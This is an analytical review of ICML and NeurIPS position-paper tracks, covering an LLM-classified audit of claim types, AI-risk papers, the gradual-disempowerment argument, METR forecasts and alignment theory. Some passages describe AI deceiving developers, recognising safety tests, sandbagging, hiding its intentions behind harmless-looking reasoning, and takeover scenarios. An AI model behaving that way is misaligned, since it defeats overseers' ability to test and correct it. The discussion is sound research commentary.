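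Only one paper stated what evidence would count against it, but Gemini rated all 191 as papers for which it could suggest a refuting observation. Yang and colleagues conclude that authors could easily make their claims testable. But a test that every paper passes can't separate clear claims from vague ones, and the result may only show that a language model can always suggest something. Because every paper passed, Yang and colleagues also couldn't make their planned comparison between falsifiability and acceptance.

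### How mixed scales nearly produced a false finding

NeurIPS reviewers rated papers from 1 to 10 and ICML reviewers from 1 to 5. When Yang and colleagues pooled the raw ratings in their audit, direction-setting papers scored higher than reformist ones, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.034). Because the scales differed, this result does not show that reviewers prefer direction-setting papers.

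The difference came from where the papers had been submitted. Of the 33 direction-setting papers, 22 (67%) were from NeurIPS, with its higher numbers, compared with 67 of the 143 reformist papers (47%). Suppose that reviewers thought all the papers equally good, and gave each one a 6 at NeurIPS or a 3 at ICML. The averages would be:

- Direction-setting: (22 × 6 + 11 × 3) / 33 = 5.0
- Reformist: (67 × 6 + 76 × 3) / 143 = 4.4

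Direction-setting papers would appear to be ahead by 0.6 points even though no reviewer had favoured them.

Yang and colleagues doubled the ICML ratings to account for the conferences' different scales. The averages became 6.29 for direction-setting papers and 6.24 for reformist ones, and the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.99). Doubling is a rough correction, since it turns a scale of 1 to 5 into one of 2 to 10, and a 3 at ICML may not have meant the same as a 6 at NeurIPS. Comparing papers within each conference avoids this problem. Direction-setting papers averaged 0.25 points higher at NeurIPS and 0.04 points higher at ICML after doubling, differences too small to show a preference.

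The corrected result weakens the explanation that direction-setting papers are scarce because reviewers mark them down. It can't rule that explanation out, because the reviews of most rejected papers are private. If reviewers had been especially harsh on ambitious proposals and the authors had kept those reviews private, the public reviews would look much as they do now.

### The comparison with influential papers

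Yang and colleagues argue that papers change what a field works on when they give other researchers an "operationalizing artifact", meaning something to build on, test against or dispute. The artifact can be small. Their examples include a way of measuring something, a benchmark proposal, a toy implementation, an audit template and a programme of experiments that could fail.

To support this, they chose a set of works from 2012 to 2022 that had changed the direction of machine learning. The set includes AlexNet, which turned computer vision towards deep learning, and the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It also includes early work on adversarial examples (inputs slightly altered to fool a model), papers on training models from human feedback, and two works that are mainly argument: Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" and "On the Dangers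 of Stochastic Parrots".

Yang and colleagues consider *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, the closest thing in this set to a pure position paper. It divided AI safety into five types of problem, including unwanted side effects and the exploitation of a badly designed reward, and suggested experiments for each. According to Yang and colleagues, these suggestions structured much of the later literature on alignment. The suggestions also made the paper unusually easy to act on, because a researcher could choose one problem and start work without first accepting any particular view of the long-term dangers of AI.

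The paper is therefore an attractive model for safety researchers who want to use the position tracks, but its title only names a topic, which today's rules don't allow.

It also shows a weakness in the audit. Yang and colleagues ran Gemini on eight of the comparison papers, using the same instructions as before.

| Paper | Claim type | Artifact score | Main artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Descriptive | 5 | New model |
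| Transformer | Reformist | 5 | New model |
| InstructGPT (human feedback, 2022) | Reformist | 5 | New model |
| Learning from human preferences (2017) | Reformist | 4 | Measurement study |
| Adversarial examples (Szegedy and others) | Descriptive | 4 | Measurement study |
| Adversarial examples (Goodfellow and others) | Descriptive | 4 | Measurement study |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Reformist | 3 | Proposed experiment |
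| "The Bitter Lesson" | Descriptive | 1 | None |

Gemini labeled none of the eight as direction-setting. Yet Yang and colleagues' example of a direction-setting claim is "ML safety should be a mainstream research agenda", which is close to what *Concrete Problems* is known for. If the classifier labels that paper reformist, the 143 reformist papers from 2025 may include others like it.

Yang and colleagues reply that the label describes a paper's text, not its later influence, and that their argument is based on the type of artifact instead. But the contrast in artifacts is also weaker than they suggest. Five of the eight papers are measurement studies, proposed experiments or papers with no artifact, and these categories make up 75% of the 2025 pool. *Concrete Problems* shares its category with 32 papers from 2025. Only the three papers that introduced new models fall outside these categories,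 and Yang and colleagues say they are not asking position papers to release models.

The audit's categories also could not detect most of the desired artifacts. There is no label for a new measurement protocol, an audit template or a toy implementation, so Gemini would probably have put a paper containing one under "measurement study" or "proposed experiment". The claim that such artifacts are rare in the pool goes beyond what the audit measured.

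Yang and colleagues chose the comparison papers by hand because the papers had succeeded, and acknowledge that the sample is not representative. Testing whether a new artifact helps a paper change the field would also require the many papers whose benchmarks and tools nobody used. Most of the eight comparison papers were also engineering or experimental research, and four appeared in the ordinary NeurIPS proceedings. Under the position tracks' rules, AlexNet would have gone to the main track. "The Bitter Lesson" is a short essay with no artifact, so argument alone can sometimes be enough to change the field.

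### Why reformist papers dominate

Yang and colleagues suggest several causes. Reviewers can check whether a benchmark is faulty, but whether the field should take up a new problem depends on how research turns out years later. Machine learning researchers also expect measurements, and a direction that nobody has pursued offers little to measure. Hiring committees may dismiss a proposal for a new direction as speculation, a greater risk for junior researchers. The review criteria do not explain what would make such a proposal good. Authors also learn from the papers they see, so an early majority of reformist papers may encourage more of them.

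The audit offers little direct evidence for these explanations, though all are plausible. If reviewers preferred claims they could check, reformist papers should have received higher ratings, but they did not. Authors may still have expected this preference and chosen their subjects accordingly, but Yang and colleagues did not ask them. They would also need data from more than one year to show that early papers influence later ones.

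They also object that reviewers had to judge "novelty, rigor, and significance" without guidance, but NeurIPS adopted those criteria only in 2026. The calls for the 2025 papers explicitly allowed arguments for or against a research direction.

A simpler explanation is that the conferences asked for reformist papers. In 2025, NeurIPS and ICML both suggested that authors write about improving how the field conducts and evaluates research. Engelhardt and Rudin also mentioned "appropriate benchmarks and validation processes" when they announced the NeurIPS track. Yang and colleagues say that the tracks were created for papers "advancing a new perspective, idea, or research direction", but neither conference's 2025 or 2026 call contains this phrase. The stated goal of the 2025 calls was to stimulate discussion, and a good critique of a popular benchmark also serves that goal.

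The NeurIPS call, unlike ICML's, also included the question of which open problems the field should focus on more. Direction-setting papers made up 23.2% of the NeurIPS pool and 11.5% of ICML's. The added question may be one reason for the difference, but the missing papers could equally explain it.

The screening at NeurIPS may also have removed some papers with new artifacts. Authors who build a tool to demonstrate a new direction can easily seem to be promoting the tool, as in the semi-technical papers that Engelhardt and Gorman desk-rejected. Yang and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

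The 2026 papers could help decide between these explanations. ICML dropped the conduct and evaluation of research from its suggested topics that year. If the calls for papers were responsible, the reformist share at ICML should fall from its 2025 level of 79.2%. But ICML also began to reward practical calls to action, which could raise the share because Gemini's instructions count any specific change of practice as reformist.

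### Four proposed changes

Yang and colleagues propose four changes to the calls and the review process:

1. Authors would state on the submission form which of the four types of claim they are making. Reviewers would see the answer, but the organisers would not use it to reject papers.
2. Every paper would include the sentence described earlier, saying what would undermine its central claim.
3. Reviewers would use different criteria for different claims. For a reformist paper, they would ask whether the criticism is correct, whether the alternative is workable and how much harm the current practice does. For a direction-setting or predictive paper, they would ask whether the proposal is specific enough to pursue, whether it is already mainstream, and what evidence would support or undermine it.
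4. The call would welcome reformist papers but express a particular interest in new directions, falsifiable predictions and positions that come with a new artifact.

Asking authors to label their own claims would take almost no effort, and their answers would show how reliable Gemini's labels are. There is less reason to use separate criteria, because reviewers already rate the two main types about equally. Authors whose papers fit both types could also choose the label that brought easier questions.

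Changing the call for papers makes the most sense if the shortage is in what authors submit. The track chairs could check this first, because they can see all the submissions, including those that aren't public. They would also need to explain how an artifact that supports a position differs from a method that belongs in the main track, or they might invite papers that their own screeners would reject.

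### Three objections

Yang and colleagues answer three objections to their proposals. One is that criticism has to come before new directions. Supporters of this view can cite the comparison papers, since researchers had to see the limits of older language models before the Transformer could replace them. Yang and colleagues reply that the 2025 pool has plenty of criticism and few new directions. But their data cover only one year, and new directions might take several years to follow.

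Another objection is that the distinction is artificial, because a typical position paper criticises one practice and proposes another. "This benchmark is saturated, so we should measure something else" is both reformist and direction-setting. Yang and colleagues accept that a single label hides this, and again rely on the type of artifact instead. This makes their argument less reliable, because the two models agreed on the type of artifact for only 60% of papers, compared with 85% for the type of claim.

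The last objection is that machine learning is an engineering discipline that advances by improving what it has. On this view, the reformist majority is healthy, and a call for new directions would bring in speculative essays that nobody could act on. Yang and colleagues answer that the field has advanced through both steady improvement and occasional changes of direction, and that they would hold direction-setting papers to the same standard of evidence. The ratings in the public reviews give them some support. If direction-setting papers were mostly empty speculation, reviewers should have rated them lower than reformist ones, but they did not.

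## How arguments about AI risk and safety strategy use the tracks

ICML's own lists show a steady minority of papers on risk, alignment and governance, most of them about present-day systems and rules rather than extinction. Yang and colleagues' audit of the 2025 papers doesn't show how many were about AI safety, because they sorted the papers by type of claim rather than by subject.

### How many papers concern AI risk

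The count below includes a paper if its main claim concerns one of these subjects:

- serious or society-wide harm from AI, including deliberate misuse
- how to make AI systems safe or aligned, or how researchers should study this
- laws, policies or institutions for governing AI

The count leaves out papers mainly about one application, such as medicine or finance, and papers about fairness, privacy, copyright, energy use, technical security, interpretability or peer review. It includes one forecasting paper because safety arguments often rely on the forecast that the paper disputes. The 2025 figure is based on titles alone because dblp lists no abstracts, and the 2026 figure is based on the titles and abstracts published by ICML.

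By this rule, 13 of the 73 position papers in 2025 (18%) and 34 of the 215 in 2026 (16%) were about AI risk, alignment or governance. The number more than doubled, but only because the whole track grew. Including papers on technical security, the welfare of AI systems and general criticism of the industry would raise the counts to roughly 18 in 2025 (25%) and 48 in 2026 (22%).

| What the authors argue | 2025 | 2026 | Example |
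|---|---|---|---|
| A risk is neglected | 2 | 7 | "AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared" |
| Research has the wrong priorities or approach | 3 | 11 | "AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective" |
| A practice or policy should change | 8 | 15 | "Strong Consumer Protection is an Inalienable Defense for AI Safety in the United States" |
| A forecast is unsound | 0 | 1 | "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially" |

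Several papers could go in more than one row, so small differences mean little. Changes to practice or policy were the largest group in both years. Only one title mentioned existential risk in 2025, and none did in 2026, although one 2026 title was about superintelligence.

The policy papers vary considerably in how they use evidence. Mansur Khan and three co-authors counted US bills on AI from 2017 to 2025 and found that only 4.23% reached any final outcome. They conclude that regulation is falling behind the technology. But most bills on any subject fail, so they would have to compare this figure with the rate for other bills to show that AI is a special case.

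Arthur Goemans and ten co-authors point out that an AI model can become more capable after release if users give it more computing time per question, connect it to better tools and software, or combine it with restricted assets. Many rules for advanced AI assume that a model's abilities depend mainly on the data and computing power used to train it, so developers test the model once, before release. That test may later no longer describe what people can do with the model. Goemans and co-authors recommend adding rules for systems, companies, agents and cloud providers.

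Two other 2026 papers raise different concerns about deception. Fengyu Duan and 23 co-authors want developers to treat AI systems that deceive them as a separate category of risk, because a developer who is deceived can't reliably find any other problem. They also recommend making sure that safety tests still work on models that can recognise a test. Vansh Gupta and seven co-authors argue that many studies of deception and similar behaviour have vague concepts, fragile experiments and too little evidence about causes. These positions are compatible, since developers may have good reason to prepare for deception before anyone has shown how common it is. But weak studies are a poor basis for deciding which models to release.

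### Gradual disempowerment, premise by premise

The one 2025 paper with existential risk in its title began as a longer preprint. Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a system that seizes control or a person who uses AI as a weapon. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without either. They make six claims:

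1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on track in two ways. They act explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and they have implicit influence because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
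4. Where a system already rewards harmful outcomes, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on each other, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse.
6. With enough drift, people could no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and might not even be able to support themselves.

The first two claims have the most evidence. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the US economy, and labour's share of income has stayed near 60% for over a century, so people do most of the work of production and decide much of what is produced. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research linking this need to public education and wider political rights. In culture, ideologies that ruined their followers tended to disappear along with them.

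This evidence shows that dependence and human influence have occurred together, but not that the first caused the second. The authors concede that the implicit kind of influence is hard to recognise because "we have never seen its absence". For the same reason, nobody can test the claim directly.

Most of the argument depends on the third claim. The authors name four pressures that would lead companies to replace people with AI. Competitors that use AI will be faster and cheaper, AI systems can be copied while workers take years to train, labour is more heavily regulated than AI, and people stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over. These are good reasons to expect automation, but they don't show that people without work lose their influence. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, but governments still seek their support. A defender could reply that pensioners live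 among workers who pay taxes and expect to retire themselves, and that if everyone were retired, they would have no such allies.

People could also lose influence while getting richer. Suppose total spending in an economy is 100 units, and consumers account for 70 of them. AI then raises the total to 1,000, of which consumers spend 140. They are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 70% to 14%, so companies have much less reason to care what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the more extreme version, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some can't afford necessities.

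Economic growth would give little warning of the milder version, since it would look excellent, and wages might not either. In the preprint's simplified model, inspired by earlier work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, the share of tasks that only people can do falls steadily to zero. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore not refute the argument, which makes it harder to test while there is still time to act. Labour's share of income would be a better indicator, because the authors expect it to fall towards zero even in the milder version.

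The fourth claim extends what companies already do. They test many versions of their content to find the most addictive one, and AI could search through far more. The fifth claim is less one-sided than the authors need it to be. A company that profits from automation can use the money to lobby for more of it, as they say, but a government can also tax those profits and share them out. The authors reply that whoever has the economic power will shape the government's choices. If so, much depends on whether voters act while they still have leverage.

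The sixth claim is about permanence. Past regimes that did terrible things still needed people to run them, so those that failed their people badly enough eventually collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a society run by AI would not have this limit, because it would not need people to run it.

### From preprint to conference paper

The preprint came out in January 2025, the month of ICML's submission deadline, and has the same six authors as the ICML version. For ICML, the title changed from "Gradual Disempowerment: Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development", which only names a topic, to "Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment", which makes a claim, as the title rule requires.

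The preprint's outline covers the economy, culture, states, the links between them and possible remedies. It has no section for opposing views, although the summary answers two obvious objections: that new technology has usually made people better off, and that people would notice and stop the process. The ICML version had to answer opposing views and fit into eight pages, far fewer than the preprint, so the authors had to cut much of the detail that supports their premises.

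### Objections to the argument

The Alignment Forum response described earlier denies that this is a separate risk, because the convincing versions need either misaligned AI or a few people with too much power. The spending example shows why this objection is serious. If consumers spend 140 of 1,000 units, somebody or something else controls the other 860. The problem is concentrated power if a few owners control that money, or misalignment if AI systems spend it on goals that nobody chose.

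Kulveit and colleagues answer in the preprint that a company's AI systems might do exactly what the company asks and still make too many decisions, too quickly, for anyone to oversee. An owner who insisted on checking them would lose business to one who didn't. Every owner could then be acting sensibly while nobody steered the economy as a whole.

Whether this counts as a new risk is partly a question of labels, but the answer affects what people should do. Making each AI system obey its owner would solve misalignment in the usual sense but leave the competitive pressure in place. The paper therefore argues that aligning individual systems is not enough. It also acknowledges that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

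A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), examines this scenario and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It argues that such accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. But AI development needs chip factories, power grids, investors and working courts. If gradual disempowerment damaged these, it might slow the AI progress that drives it. This objection is stronger against the extreme version of the scenario, in which basic supply chains fail. In the milder version the economy thrives, so AI companies would have all the money and infrastructure they needed.

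### Work, outside testing and open-ended agents

"AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work" was one of 12 position papers that ICML chose for talks in 2025, while the disempowerment paper was a poster. Its title claims that work should come before other safety problems, which is harder to defend than the claim that AI threatens jobs. A reader who accepts the threat can still think that researchers with safety training would do more good on another problem.

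In 2026, Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez made a similar complaint, that safety research had paid little attention to economic risks, but they made a narrower request, for governance researchers to study "token taxes". These are surcharges on the use of AI models, collected at the point of sale. A government could tax use within its borders even if the company runs the model from another country. The proposal is also relevant to the third claim about disempowerment, because the tax would replace some of the revenue that governments lose when people stop earning taxable wages. Irwin and co-authors discuss the objections that the taxes could stifle innovation and that leading AI countries could block them.

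"In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough", a 2025 spotlight on how companies test their models, calls in its subtitle for outside evaluation and "flaw disclosure", a way for outsiders to report faults. dblp lists 34 authors, led by Shayne Longpre and Kevin Klyman. A position paper with that many authors also works as a joint statement, which a company can't easily dismiss as one critic's opinion. But double-blind reviewers don't see the names, so the authors' standing can help the paper only after acceptance.

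In a 2026 paper, Jessica Dai, Inioluwa Raji, Benjamin Recht and Irene Chen make a related proposal for deployed AI systems. They want ordinary users to be able to report problems, and someone to combine the reports over time to reveal patterns that no single user could see.

The demand in "Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents" (2026) sounds the strictest of these. Ivaxi Sheth and four co-authors argue that agents which keep inventing new behaviour become unpredictable, may develop unwanted goals and are hard to control once they have moved beyond their original design. The title suggests that nobody should deploy such agents until they are safe, but in the abstract the authors ask that people examine the risks before large-scale deployment. A company could do that and then deploy the agents anyway. A regulator would have to know which policy the authors meant and how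 safe the agents would need to be.

ICML put this paper in the same poster session as one with an almost opposite recommendation. In "Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual", Parnian Behdin, Kevin Roice and Golnaz Mesbahi argue that agents should keep learning after deployment, because the world changes and a fixed agent falls behind. But an agent that keeps learning may come to differ from the version that passed its safety tests. Neither abstract mentions the other paper's concern, so an attendee who saw both posters could have raised an objection to each that its abstract doesn't answer.

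### A forecast that later data can test

Most of these arguments will take years to settle. The argument in "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially" can be settled sooner because the paper makes dated predictions from fitted curves.

The dispute is about METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people need to do it, and most of the tasks involve software. GPT-4, for example, has a time horizon of about four minutes. In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019.

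Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the preprint of the ICML paper, took METR's results for 15 leading models and fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

*h* = *γ* · *σ*(*δ*₁*d* + *δ*₂)

Here *h* is the time horizon, *d* is the model's release date, and *σ* is a sigmoid, a function that rises from 0 to 1, steeply in the middle and slowly at both ends. The curve levels off at *γ*. Its steepest point, the inflection, is halfway up, and growth slows after that. METR had also considered a sigmoid and put the inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before they posted the preprint.

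That date depends on very little data, since only three of the 15 models (Grok-4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max) came out after it. It also depends on their choice to fit the curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in its logarithm. If a curve predicts four minutes for a model that manages two, and 170 minutes for one that manages 160, the first prediction is off by a factor of two and the second by only 6%. But the squared errors are 4 and 100, so the sigmoid fit gives the second error 25 times as much weight. As a result, the few most recent models largely determine the curve.

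The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues accept that this comparison is unfair, because they chose their curve to make this error small and METR did not. They also fitted a more flexible exponential model, which had an error of 2,875 even though it could have reproduced METR's curve almost exactly. Its error could be eight times larger than METR's only if the fitting procedure was not minimizing this error.

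Their second argument is more interesting because it gives a reason for growth to slow. They treat a model's capability as the product of two technologies, the base language model and its training in step-by-step reasoning, each of which improves along its own S-curve. When one levels off, the other can keep capability growing, so two temporary improvements can look like one lasting trend. They estimate that base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its own on 6 June 2026.

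They prove a theorem about a simplified version with any number of technologies. With two, capability at first grows like *e*²ˣ, where *x* is time, then roughly like *e*ˣ after the first technology levels off, and stops growing after the second does. The percentage rate of growth can only fall in this version. They add that a new breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would restart growth.

Their forecast and METR's stay close until about 3 July 2026 and then diverge. In October 2026, METR's public chart still ended just before that date. The last system on the chart was Claude Mythos, from May 2026, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which refits the same data with new statistical models.

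Measurements from after July 2026 can help decide between the forecasts. The table shows what different patterns of growth would imply for November 2026, assuming the horizon was one hour in March 2025, 20 months earlier.

| Basis | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR's original trend, doubling every seven months from one hour | About 7 hours |
| Sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025 | At most 6 hours, even if the horizon in June 2025 was as high as 3 hours |
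| Faster growth, doubling every four months from one hour | 32 hours |

The sigmoid row follows from the fact that the curve can never exceed twice its value at the inflection point. A 7-hour horizon would not settle the dispute, because a small measurement error could explain the difference. A 32-hour horizon would be far too long for the sigmoid and much longer than even METR's original trend implies.

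The two-part model also predicts a limit to future growth. If reasoning passed its inflection in June 2026 and base models had nearly levelled off, the horizon could at most roughly double after that. On METR's original trend, it would double by early January 2027 and keep growing, so later measurements could show which forecast was closer. If growth continued, a defender of the model could say that a new breakthrough had occurred, which the model allows. But the authors never defined what would count as a breakthrough, so this defence could be used against any result.

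Their warning about methods applies whichever curve is right. They called for more rigorous ways to evaluate forecasts, since both they and METR had judged their curves on the same data used to fit them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* also questions how useful the horizon is as a measure of capability. But a critic who doubts the measure can't use it to show that progress is slowing.

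The conference format may have made the paper sound more certain than its authors were. The preprint's title is phrased as a question and offers "A Competing Hypothesis". In the text, the authors call continued exponential growth plausible and say they don't mean to give a definitive rebuttal. The ICML title denies exponential growth outright, although the authors still say in the abstract that they aren't offering a rigorous forecast of their own. ICML requires a title to state a position, which encourages firm claims, though "Exponential Growth Is Less Certain Than METR Suggests" would also have met the requirement.

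### What publication changed

The clearest signs of influence concern gradual disempowerment. In August 2025, a month after the conference, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* included a flowchart of such a scenario, in which AI becomes capable and widespread, displaces people from their jobs, and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. The paper describes this as a transition to an "AI-dominated economy", which matches a section heading in the gradual disempowerment preprint. The flowchart keeps the economic part of the argument but omits the more original claim that states and cultures serve people partly because they need people.

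By August 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?* could treat gradual disempowerment as a new class of risk scenario with several versions by different authors. People had taken up the idea, but ICML may have had little to do with it. The preprint came out about six months before the conference, and anyone writing a paper for August 2025 had probably already read it. A citation of the preprint would look the same whether or not ICML had accepted the paper.

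Acceptance has a more visible effect inside the tracks. Kulveit and Raymond Douglas returned in 2026 with two other co-authors and a more practical proposal, "AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans". They argue that testing AI on its own makes replacing people the goal, and that researchers should measure how well people and AI perform together. Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson had argued for something similar in the 2025 track. One of the two opposing 2026 papers on model collapse explicitly places itself among other recent position papers on the subject, so authors have begun to answer one another in the tracks.

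Other 2026 papers share themes with the disempowerment argument, though they may not draw on it. David Guzman Piedrahita and ten co-authors, for example, warn that AI could damage a society's ability to govern itself. They distinguish this concern from loss of control and complete automation, and focus on harm from current systems that assist people, such as floods of AI-written submissions that paralyse agencies.

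There is no clear sign so far that a government or an AI company changed a policy because of one of these papers. Such an effect would be hard to establish, because many other people make the same demands found in "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" and the papers on regulation.

arXiv's 2025 rule will make the effect of the tracks easier to measure. A paper that first appears there after acceptance owes its early readers on that server to the conference, and researchers could compare its citations with those of similar papers posted earlier. They would have to allow for authors who find another way in. Ge and colleagues posted their preprint in February 2026, months before the conference, as a "note" built around a data analysis, and called it a position paper only at ICML.

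## Whether theoretical alignment research has a home in the tracks

Theoretical alignment research is the study of what it would mean for an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, and under what conditions it would do so. It produces theorems, formal definitions, conceptual distinctions, research agendas and long arguments about systems that don't exist yet. Of the 34 papers on AI risk, alignment and governance at ICML 2026, only three are clearly theoretical in this sense.

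### Theorems, definitions and agendas

A new theorem is a research result, so it belongs in the main track, where alignment theorists already publish. For example, in a 2022 NeurIPS paper, Joar Skalse and colleagues proved that optimising an imperfect measure of a goal can lead to worse results on the goal itself unless strong conditions hold.

Theorems can also serve as premises in a position paper. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects results about how hard it is to verify alignment. According to one, checking whether a simple neural network has a given alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method stays practical for all large networks. For a system as powerful as a general-purpose computer, the problem is undecidable, so no program can always give the right answer.

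An author could conclude that developers should stop promising verified alignment. This is a position, but the theorems alone don't establish it, because they describe the worst case and developers might deliberately build a system that is easy to verify. Großmann accepts that restricted systems may escape these limits.

Definitions are harder to place. A definition that leads to a theorem can go to the main track, but a definition alone is not much of a result. It can become a position if its authors argue that others should adopt it. ICML accepted several such papers in 2026, though not about alignment. Sangyeon Yoon and two co-authors want researchers to use "machine unlearning" only for removing the influence of specified training data, and to find other names for training a model to refuse requests. Rachel Lawrence and Jacqueline Maasch define valid and sound reasoning for AI systems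 and provide a checklist for researchers reporting on it.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) defines the alignment problem using the principal-agent framework from economics, which describes what can go wrong when one party acts on behalf of another. Its stated aim is to clarify when alignment problems arise, not to offer new methods, and it does not propose a large change in practice. It appeared at FAccT, and its title would not have met the position tracks' title rule.

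Research agendas fit the tracks more easily because they say what people should work on. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that researchers should make human flourishing a technical target, in addition to preventing harm, and suggests how to do this in data selection, training and evaluation. But it also discusses public constitutions, audits, dispute resolution and the moral status of AI. To fit a position track, it would probably have to focus on one or two proposals and say who should carry them out. Papers that set a new direction were uncommon in the 2025 tracks.

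### Three meanings of "alignment"

In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Švarc and Bagiński (2026) draw a conceptual distinction and add recommendations based on it, since the distinction alone doesn't imply any. They point out that alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word needs to say what they want to align and with what. They describe three common answers.

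| Concept | A system is misaligned if | What researchers try to align | The standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | It falls short of doing what people want it to do | Behaviour they can measure on particular tasks | The developers' intentions |
| Social Judiciousness | It creates or worsens harmful trends in society | AI systems in real use | A moral or social standard from outside |
| Takeover Avoidance | It optimises for undesirable effects in the world | The goals of future, highly capable systems | Goals that don't lead to a takeover |

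Suppose a company trains a chatbot to invent fewer facts. Researchers who worry about misinformation would welcome this, but those who worry about AI takeover might object unless the company also added safeguards, because the training could make the model more capable in dangerous ways. For example, a more accurate picture of its own situation might help the model hide its goals or deliberately do badly on a safety test.

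Jha and colleagues trace this disagreement to what each group fears. Takeover is a danger only if AI systems are highly competent. Social harm can come from competent systems, such as a persuasive model used for manipulation, or from incompetent ones, such as a model with learned biases that a police department relies on.

Task Reliability can conflict with both of the other ideals. A recommender system that maximises clicks may do exactly what its developers want while making its users addicted or more polarised. Developers can also train a model to write reasoning that looks harmless. The model then passes their checks, but it may have learned to hide its intentions rather than change them.

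The authors explain these conflicts with a distinction between positive alignment (having the properties people want) and negative alignment (lacking the properties they don't want). They accept that the two can look identical in logic. Let *D*(*a*) mean that the system performs action *a*, and *W*(*a*) that its developers want it to. They write positive alignment as

*D*(*a*) → *W*(*a*) for every action *a*

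and negative alignment as

not *W*(*a*) → not *D*(*a*) for every action *a*.

The positive and negative senses are equivalent, but the paper argues that a difference appears in practice, because developers can test whether a model does well on a fixed task but can't list every way it might go wrong. It cites two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, that invented facts more often than the earlier GPT-4.5. If such models also do better on mathematics tests, they have improved in the positive sense and got worse in the negative one.

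The paper's formula for positive alignment is an odd choice. A system that never does anything satisfies it, because it never does anything unwanted. "The system does what we want" is closer to *W*(*a*) → *D*(*a*), which means that the system performs every action its developers want. An idle system doesn't satisfy this formula but still satisfies the one for negative alignment. The two kinds of alignment would then differ in logic as well as in practice, which would have strengthened the paper's case.

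### From a distinction to a position

The paper makes five recommendations, and most of them tell a particular group what to do:

1. Researchers should separate broad policy aims, such as preventing gradual disempowerment, from the properties of models that they study.
2. They should be open about differences in method, especially about how much speculation they accept.
3. They should say what they are trying to align and with what, and major conferences should divide alignment into subareas with their own reviewers.
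4. They should use more specific terms. For example, a study of what today's models seem to prefer could call its subject "Preference Alignment", so that readers don't mistake it for direct evidence about takeover.
5. They should explain these differences to policymakers. The EU's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent but doesn't distinguish between the three ideals, although an audit for demographic bias needs different methods from one for a model's ability to copy itself.

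Without this list, the paper would be a taxonomy. Jha had already published an informal one with Peli Grietzer, "The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'", on the Alignment Forum in May 2024. The ICML paper adds the recommendations and replies to objections that the track calls for.

One objection is that all three concepts are parts of a single ideal. Jha and colleagues answer that no single ideal can unify them if a step towards one is a step away from another. This doesn't follow. A drug can lower blood pressure and damage the kidneys, but doctors still have one ideal of health that covers both. Jha and colleagues also compare the three concepts to "red all over" and "green all over", which can't both be true of the same object. But one AI system could be reliable, socially beneficial and safe from takeover. The paper's examples support the more modest claim in its title, that people who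 pursue different ideals will sometimes have competing priorities.

Another objection is that such conflicts are rare. The paper acknowledges that some measures, such as filtering training data, can serve several ideals, but it argues that anyone who expects the ideals to agree in general needs to argue for it. A critic could likewise ask for an argument that conflicts are common, since a few examples don't show how often they occur. To find out, the paper suggests measuring how often training that reduces invented facts also improves abilities useful for deception.

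They defend the lack of data by saying that researchers can't measure a conflict until they have defined its two sides. This is a good reason to publish conceptual work before the experiments, but later authors can easily treat the concepts as findings. Großmann, for example, cites the paper as having shown that improving one kind of alignment can worsen another. Whether that happens in the example about invented facts is still an open empirical question.

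### Formal work with a thesis

"Interestingness is an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress", by Vincent Herrmann and Jürgen Schmidhuber, was one of the more mathematical position papers at ICML in 2026. It is about AI systems that keep learning without a fixed goal, not alignment, but its acceptance shows that formal work can enter the track.

The paper uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A million digits of π look random, but a short program can calculate them. The calculation takes time, so under a strict time limit the shortest program that works may have to contain all the digits. As the limit is relaxed, shorter programs become usable, and each reduction in length counts as compression progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether past progress on an object predicts further progress. If it does, a learning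 system could use past progress to choose what to study next.

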